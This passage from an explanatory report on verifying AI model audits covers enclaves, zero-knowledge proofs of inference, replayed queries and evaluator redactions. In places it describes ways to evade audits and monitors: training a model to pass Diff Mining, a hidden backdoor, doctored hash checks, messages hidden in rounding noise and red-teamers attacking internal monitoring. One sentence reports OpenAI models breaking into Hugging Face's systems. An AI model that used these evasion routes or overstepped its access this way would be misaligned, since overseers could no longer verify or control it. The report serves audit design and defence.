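Together, the two models take up four terabytes, nearly twice what the eight-chip server can hold. Some methods don't need both models loaded at once. A program can subtract weights one matrix at a time, and for Diff Mining it can run M1 on the auditor's texts, save about nine gigabytes of logits, unload M1 and then run M2. Logit diff amplification needs both models at every token, so it would take two servers whose enclaves check each other's reports and exchange logits over an encrypted connection.

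Exploratory audits are harder to support. The published design runs a program that the auditor and regulator agreed on beforehand, but an auditor who finds a strange feature in M2 wants to look at the texts that activate it, form a hypothesis and run another test. The enclave could allow several rounds and sign an entry for each. But every round also reveals something about the weights, so the parties would need rules about what may leave the enclave.

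Even then, the signed statement would not show that M2 descends from M1. To show that, the enclave would also have to replay parts of the summer's training, or the log would have to contain earlier evidence of them.

### Services that publish measurements

Some companies already run public AI services in enclaves. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers confidential inference, in which a language model runs inside an Intel enclave. Microsoft publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, as Bicakci explains. Customers can compare a server's report with that policy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, keeps a public log of its server software. The phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software from the log.

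No leading developer is known to offer such proof for the interface through which it sells its main models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI in use, found that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference, and that Google's interface for Gemini did not offer enclaves even though Google's cloud business rents them out. According to Bicakci, Anthropic has published a technical design for confidential inference, but a design alone does not let Claude users verify which model is running.

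### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The developer commits to M2's weights once. For a given prompt, it then produces a file showing that the reply came from the committed weights, and anyone can check the file without seeing the weights.

To see how checking can be cheaper than recomputing, take a single matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

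A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 3n². For n = 8,192, that is about 2,700 times less work. If the numbers are integers modulo a prime p and even one entry of C is wrong, the test succeeds with a probability of at most 1/p. Practical systems extend this idea to the whole model, so that the checker never handles the matrices, and they draw random values from a hash of the developer's commitments, so that the developer can't choose convenient ones.

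The test works only with exact integers, so the developer has to convert the model to integers and replace functions such as the exponential with lookup tables. As with proofs of training, the resulting proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips perform.

Costs have fallen quickly. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its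 provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- One Nvidia H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is good for about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

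At that rate, a developer that proved every reply would need about 72 extra chips for each one that serves users. Proving a sample is affordable. If an auditor picked 1,000 of Maverick's requests at random, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 2.6 hours, for less than $10 at $3 an hour. Proofs for M2 would cost more if it used more of its parameters for each token. The developer would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones the auditor picked.

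Those proofs would not fully cover the 1,000 replies. Solberg (2026), who compares FlashProve with his own system in *Sable*, points out that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after the 1,024-token window. That is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, so a developer could prove M1's and M2's scores on such a test without revealing either model. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser criterion. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short can still pass as complete.

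Sable proves every token, the sampling and where the reply stopped. It handles models with up to about 32 billion parameters, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a request of 4,096 tokens, a proof costs about 6.4 cents, and Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2⁻¹⁰³. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret set of weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public, which rules it out for M2.

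Converting the model to integers changes its answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the figure is between 90.6% and 93.2%, depending on the text. The developer could avoid a mismatch by serving the integer version to users, in which case the auditor should examine that version too. If the developer serves the original, even an honest developer's replies will often fail to match the proof.

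*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the original computation, including its rounding, by checking randomly chosen pieces and allowing a small error in each. A provider that gets half of the computation wrong escapes 105 random checks with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give it only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping. But at these settings, the rule permits a provider to skip slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 691 checks in each of three groups instead of 105, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has completed full proofs only for small models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

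*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that takes even less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value of a run, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the commitment takes six milliseconds and verification takes 12. One path covers a tiny part of the model, so the check would probably miss a change to a few weights. Each check also discloses some real weights.

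### Re-running logged queries

The auditor can also have M2 answer old prompts again. The service logs each prompt with its settings, random seed and reply, and publishes a hash of the log every day. Later, the auditor reruns a random sample of the logged prompts through M2 on trusted hardware. Because M2's weights are secret, that hardware would probably be an enclave on the developer's premises, which checks the weights against the audited root. Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE re-runs a few layers at a time, so its enclave never has to hold the whole model.

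Re-running 1% of the queries adds about 1% to the computing bill. If another model wrote 1% of the replies and the auditor can recognise each one, a sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample comes from real traffic, so it can contain rare phrases no auditor would think to type.

Two honest runs of the same model can give different replies, which makes a substituted reply harder to recognise. The order in which a chip adds and rounds numbers varies from run to run, as it does when an auditor replays training. Suppose M2's two most likely next tokens have logits of 17.03125 and 17.03120. A rounding difference of 0.0001 can swap them. M2 then continues from the different token, so the rest of the reply changes too. *EigenAI* (2026) describes how operation order affects logits and, through them, tokens. If rounding changes one token in a thousand, two honest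 runs of a 1,000-token reply will differ 63% of the time. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that an auditor cannot verify anything by simply comparing the two outputs, because even a correct computation may not match.

One response is to measure how far the outputs diverge and tolerate small differences. *DiFR* does this with the random seed and a trusted copy of the model. Within 300 tokens, it scored a randomly chosen run of a model compressed to four bits as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run more than 99.9% of the time. The provider does no extra work, because the reply itself is the evidence. *TOPLOC* has the provider supply a compact fingerprint of the model's activations along with the reply. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two runs used different types of graphics chip.

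Any tolerance for small differences leaves a dishonest provider some room to cheat, and an attacker could hide messages in variations that an auditor would attribute to rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore aims for exact matches. It found that outputs are repeatable if the hardware, software versions, weights and division of work among chips stay the same and the auditor knows how many requests the chip processed together. A developer would have to log that number for every query. The researchers also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding decisions of four Nvidia chips, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100, so an auditor doesn't need the same chip as the developer. With exact matching, the last digits also reveal which hardware and software produced an output.

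The weak point is the log, because a developer that answered some queries with M1 could leave them out or replace M1's replies with new ones from M2 before publishing the hash. If the service gave users a signed receipt for every reply, anyone with a receipt could check that the log contains the same reply, and a few users would be enough to expose a doctored log.

### Comparing the three approaches

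| Approach | What it proves | Cost | Readiness for a model the size of M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with remote attestation | A genuine chip started the named software, which loaded weights with the named hash | Under 7% extra on recent graphics chips; about 48 times the price in Schnabl and colleagues' processor-based prototype | One server could hold M2, with little memory to spare; cloud companies sell such services, but leading developers do not offer them for their main models |
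| Zero-knowledge proof | An integer version of the committed model produced the checked token or reply | 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model (FlashProve) | The largest model so far has 400 billion parameters; affordable for samples, far too expensive for all traffic |
| Re-running a sample | Sampled replies match the audited model, exactly or within a tolerance | One extra run per sampled reply | Needs no new mathematics, but does need complete logs, saved seeds and a trusted machine large enough for M2 |

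The word "proves" fits the zero-knowledge row best. That method relies on mathematics and on the software that implements it. Anthropic's team checked FlashProve's design with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Pogorelec notes that the check does not cover the program that produces the proofs, and that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports the release under the label "intermediate progress".

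For M2, the cheapest convincing arrangement probably combines three methods. Enclaves would serve ordinary traffic, and the auditor would re-run a random sample of it on different hardware to catch a broken enclave that signed false reports. A few zero-knowledge proofs could settle disputes about particular replies.

### What still rests on trust

An enclave's report is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's signing keys. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon both designed the enclaves and owned the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But this puts the secrets in several places, and a flaw in any one of the chips could leak them. Song points out that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, on which some leading developers run their models.

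Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read or alter the contents of enclaves. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which M2's developer has because it owns its machines and keeps them in its own buildings.

Each attestation report covers one server at one time. That is enough for a user who checks every reply, but an auditor who wants to say that "the public uses M2" also needs to know about the other servers. The developer could attest a thousand servers and answer part of its traffic from a few hundred others that run a different model. Only the users of those other servers could notice, and only if their apps required a report. A log with receipts has the same limit, because it covers only the services that issue receipts.

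Outsiders don't query the models a developer uses internally, so they never request a report, a proof or a receipt for them. A successor to M2 could be writing the developer's code on machines that appear in no log. Each graphics chip has its own built-in key, so in principle the chip maker could count the chips that have produced reports and compare the total with the number it sold to the developer. The difference would show how much computing power the audit had not reached, but not which models were running on it.

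## Confidentiality against verifiability

A secure enclave could let an auditor test the new model without seeing its weights. For now, outside evaluators mostly work under contract, often on site at the developer, and publish only what the contract allows. These arrangements protect real secrets, but they also limit which of the audit's assumptions the auditor can check and how much of the evidence anyone else will see.

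### What each side wants to keep private

The developer's most valuable secret is the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model while avoiding nearly all of that cost.

Architecture and training methods are also worth stealing. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If M2's developer improves at that pace, what it learned between March and September reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7. A rival who obtained all of it could match M2 with about 40% less computation.

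Some reasons for secrecy are less respectable. A developer may hide its training data to defend itself against copyright claims. It may also prefer to be vague about which version of a model an evaluator tested. The version that does best in an audit may not be the one customers like best, so the developer could submit one version for the audit and sell a different one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders tell versions apart without learning anything else about them.

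The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on how developers can safely give evaluators access. The project, which Google funded, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Its results appear in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each risk under each of six types of access, ranging from queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure.

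Hurel and colleagues want developers to limit how long evaluators have access and to give them no more access than the task requires. Both principles are awkward for a comparison audit, because the auditor of M2 needs M1, which the developer may already have retired, and will need M2 again to audit its successor.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that a developer sees can end up in the next model's training data, and a good score then means little. Bucknall and colleagues give this as a reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" ARC-AGI puzzles and not the fully held-out ones. Tests of hacking skills can also contain dangerous information.

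In a comparison audit, knowing the auditor's method can be as useful to a developer as knowing the specific tests. A developer that expects the auditor to run ordinary web text through both models can train the new model, M2, to behave like its predecessor, M1, on that text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin did much the same when they hid their whale backdoor from Diff Mining. If the developer has to publish M2's hash before the auditor reveals any tests, it can no longer adjust M2 to them. But this works only once, because the developer will know the method by the time it trains the next model, M3.

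Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the corresponding sets for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

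For M2, P_M ∩ R_E contains the weights, the logits and the summer's training records. P_E ∩ R_M contains the auditor's program, because a developer will want to read any program before running it next to the weights. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, so R_E also includes the assurance that the file labelled M1 is the March model. They argue that existing methods of outside evaluation handle mutual privacy badly, and that few people consider the evaluator's privacy.

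### What a comparison adds to the risk

An ordinary white-box audit exposes one model, while a comparison exposes two models and the difference between them. A thief who already has M2 gains little by also stealing the older, weaker M1. The weight difference, w₂ − w₁, is more sensitive because anyone who has M1 can add it to M1's weights and obtain M2.

The difference may also be much smaller than either model. In a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the 20 largest directions of change take up

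20 × (8,192 + 8,192) ≈ 328,000 numbers

compared with 67 million for the whole matrix, or about 0.5%. For a two-terabyte model, that comes to about 10 gigabytes. An auditor who took home what looked like a summary of the weight difference could be carrying much of what the summer's training did. How much depends on how concentrated the change is, and a long run of reinforcement learning may spread it over many more directions.

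An auditor can also use logits to work out a model's width, which the developer may never have published. M2 produces its 150,000 logits by multiplying an activation of 8,192 numbers by its output matrix, so every list of logits lies in a space of only 8,192 dimensions. Diff Mining's suggested settings collect 30,000 such lists, and the auditor can find the width by counting how many of them are linearly independent. Bucknall and colleagues mention inferences of this kind as a reason why developers restrict logits. The width is also useful evidence, because a difference in width between two models would disprove a claim that one came from the other by ordinary further training.

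Suppose the auditor takes home only a list of 100 words from Diff Mining. With a vocabulary of 150,000 words, the list contains at most

100 × log₂(150,000) ≈ 1,720 bits ≈ 215 bytes

A malicious program would need more than nine billion runs to smuggle out M2's weights in such lists, so limiting the size of the output protects the weights almost completely. But 100 words might well reveal a secret that fits in one sentence, such as the fact that the developer trained M2 on a large collection of chip-design exercises.

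The taskforce rated types of access in general. The table applies its seven risks to what the auditor of M2 might hold.

| What the auditor holds | Approximate size | Main risks | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to M1 and M2 | None | Bypassed safeguards; reconstruction from replies | Little that customers can't buy, unless the developer removed the safeguards for the audit |
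| All logits on the chosen texts | 9 GB per model | Reconstruction | The model's width, and better material for training an imitation |
| One layer's activations for a crosscoder | 16 TB per model | Reconstruction; accidental exposure | A detailed record of how one layer represents text |
| The largest directions of the weight difference | 10 GB | Theft, by anyone who has M1 | An approximation of M2 |
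| Both sets of weights | 4 TB | Theft; manipulation | Both models, which the thief could then strip of their safeguards |
| An account on the developer's systems | None | Stolen credentials; persistent access | Whatever the account can open |

### Five ways to arrange the audit

The developer could send the auditor the weights of both M1 and M2, so that the auditor could run every comparison in private and return to the files when somebody invents a better method. If the developer published M1's hash in March, the auditor could confirm that the M1 file is the one hashed then. To check that M2 descends from M1 by the stated steps, the auditor would also need the summer's training data and intermediate checkpoints. With a trusted copy of M2, the auditor could also run interface tests on the public service, which are good at catching honest mistakes.

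The developer would have to trust the auditor's security, and the auditor couldn't prove afterwards that it had deleted every copy. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor with a copy of M2 would attract more determined attackers.

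Most current arrangements for deep access bring the auditor to the model. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, roughly what its own risk-assessment teams use, according to a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's terms (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices. OpenAI approves them first and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

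In such a room, the auditor of M2 could run any comparison that the developer permitted and ask its engineers about odd results. But the developer can log every prompt on its own machines, so the auditor's tests don't stay private. The hash check is also only reliable if the computer that runs it can be trusted. A dishonest developer could set up its storage to return the real M1 when a program computes the hash and the doctored M1 when a program loads the model. The auditor could prevent this by bringing a separate machine into the room, copying the files to it and leaving its disks behind to be destroyed.

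An auditor working inside the company can also look up which checkpoint the production servers load, and look again a week later. But those records belong to the developer, so the auditor can use them to rule out a mix-up more confidently than deliberate deception.

In one arrangement, the auditor writes a comparison program, and the developer runs it and returns the output. The developer will read the program first, so the auditor's method is no longer secret. The auditor also has to trust that the program ran on the predecessor (M1) and the new model (M2). If the auditor saved some of M1's public answers earlier, the program could give the supposed M1 the same prompts and compare its answers. This would probably expose an unrelated model, but a doctored M1 might well pass because it differs so little from the real one.

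Exploring this way is also slow, because an auditor who finds a strange feature has to write another program and wait for the result. With each new program, the developer learns more about what the auditor suspects.

An enclave can run the comparison without letting either side see inside. Both models and the auditor's program enter it encrypted, and only an agreed result comes out. Remote attestation lets each side confirm which software is running before it sends anything. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has piloted such an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. For M2, the enclave would compare M1's hash with the one from March and stop if they differed.

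The developer can't read the auditor's program in this arrangement, so the limit on output size assures it that the program won't leak the weights. Mutual secrecy also makes honest errors harder to find. If a bug made the program skip half of M2's layers, the developer could not see the bug, and the auditor would see only a short, plausible list of changes.

With a **written attestation**, the developer compares M1 and M2 itself, and a senior employee signs a statement that the developer used the right files and found no other important change. This is unrelated to the remote attestation that chips provide. The auditor can't check any of the four premises, but a named person is responsible for the statement. If the developer also published the hashes, a court or regulator could test part of the statement years later.

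Sometimes the only evidence is a statement, for example that nobody at the company uses a differently trained copy of M2. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers such cases by barring Apollo from publishing information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

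Outsiders can still find problems in a developer's own account. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. This kind of review can catch a weak argument or a counting error, but it might miss a doctored M1, because the developer's documents could all agree with one another.

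The table shows what the auditor of M2 can check in each arrangement, assuming that the developer published M1's hash in March.

| Arrangement | Enough of both models? | M1 unchanged since March? | M2 descends from M1? | M2 is the model in use? | Tests stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent to the auditor | Yes | Yes | Only with training records | Partly, by interface tests | Yes |
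| Supervised room | Yes, if the developer permits the tools | Yes, on the auditor's own machine | Only with training records | Partly, from the developer's records | No |
| Auditor's code, run by the developer | For planned tests | On trust | On trust | On trust | No |
| Enclave closed to both | For planned tests | Yes | Only if the enclave replays training | Only if the public service also runs in attested enclaves | Yes |
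| Written attestation | No | On trust | On trust | On trust | Yes, if the auditor runs any |

For a first comparison of M1 and M2, a supervised room with the auditor's own machine seems like the best compromise, because searching for unlisted changes requires exploration and enclaves are poorly suited to that. Enclaves suit standard tests that the auditor wants to repeat on every new release without showing them to the developer.

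### What the auditor may publish

Readers see only what the developer doesn't redact, however much the auditor learns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

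Under the terms that Сизов quotes, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best test so far of how much readers get to see. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's sources included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with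 a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers cannot see most of the reasons for them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

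According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that report, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR's staff had been working on the assessment for months, so the report may have come under older terms. The newer terms would not necessarily have left much more visible, because they allow redaction of model architectures, and it's hard to describe a comparison of two models' internals without touching on their architecture.

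Outside assessments don't always involve heavy redaction. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. A comparison audit is likely to look more like the November case, however, because explaining what changed between M1 and M2 largely means explaining how the developer improved its model, which is what rivals would most like to know.

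A public version can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

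Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to obtain the full report and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena.

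OpenAI's agreements allow similar redactions. The table compares the published terms.

| Assessment | What the developer may keep out | What the evaluator may disclose about it | Who else gets the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Its view of whether each redaction was justified | Not announced |
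| METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic refused it to the Commons committee |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Not announced |
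| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce's arrangement is unusual because a committee independent of OpenAI's executives receives the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it is no substitute for an outside reader.

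### What a reader can still verify

Suppose the auditor of M2 finds a fourth important change. The summer's training taught M2 to plan much further ahead, and the auditor can't explain this without describing a new training method. The developer redacts the passage. If the auditor must also stay silent about the redaction, the published report lists three changes and falsely presents them as the only important ones. If the auditor may disclose the redaction, they can state that there were four important changes, that one is confidential, and that they consider it safe. Readers then know that the public list is incomplete, but they have to rely on the auditor's judgement about the fourth change.

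That judgement may be hard to make. METR noted that much of the evidence redacted from its November report had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

Without the confidential evidence, a reader of the report on M2 could still check several things:

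- The hash of M1 in the report matches the one that the developer published in March.
- M2 gives shorter answers and refuses fewer harmless medical questions, as anyone with access to both public models can test.
- The auditor's methods find planted changes in open models, if the auditor has published the code.
- Other evaluators who had similar access agree.

None of these would tell the reader whether the list is complete.

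The auditor could also make the redacted text checkable later by publishing its hash. A short passage needs one precaution, because a rival could hash thousands of likely sentences until one matched. The auditor would therefore add a long random string r, publish

H(r ‖ redacted text)

and keep r secret. If a court or parliamentary committee later obtained the passage and r, it could confirm that nobody had rewritten the text in the meantime. With one hash for each redaction, the developer could release passages one at a time.

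Redactions could also expire. If algorithmic progress halves the necessary computation every eight months, the field becomes eight times as efficient in two years, so a method from the summer of 2026 would probably be of little use to a rival by the summer of 2028. The auditor's finding could still matter then if M2 or models derived from it were in use.

### How much access is worth the risk

One reason to limit access is that a developer can repeat an incomplete audit with better access but cannot take back a stolen copy of M2. A leak could also endanger people outside the company, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards, and details of its training could help rivals build powerful models faster. Every outsider with an account adds a little to these risks.

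Limited access has also produced useful work. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, without needing any weights to leave the company. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

Much of this argument applies only to copies of the weights outside the developer's buildings. Auditors who work inside don't create such copies, and they can limit other leaks through their own rules. METR has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename (METR 2026). Some of the most useful evidence also reveals no trade secrets. A published hash of M1 reveals nothing about its weights, so the risk of theft doesn't justify a developer's refusal to publish one.

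Reviews of a developer's documents also depend on the developer's honesty. The METR review that found the miscounted survey answer relied on the survey being real. An auditor who has to consider that M1 may have been doctored can't assume that the M1 file is genuine.

Apollo Research argues for deep access by pointing to what limited testing has missed. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo says that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

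Some evidence suggests that people learn more when they have inside access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's November report also seems to have changed its own staff's minds. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

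When an evaluator has deep access but its report is heavily redacted, readers must trust the evaluator for some of what they would otherwise have to trust the developer for. This is a gain if the evaluator is competent and has no stake in the result. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, devices and workspace. But evaluators also depend on developers for their next invitation, which gives them a reason to soften public criticism, though Apollo's open dispute with OpenAI shows that they don't always do so.

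The summer's training records are the hardest of M2's secrets to work around. The auditor needs them to trace M2 back to M1, but the developer has the most reason to withhold them because a rival would look at them first.
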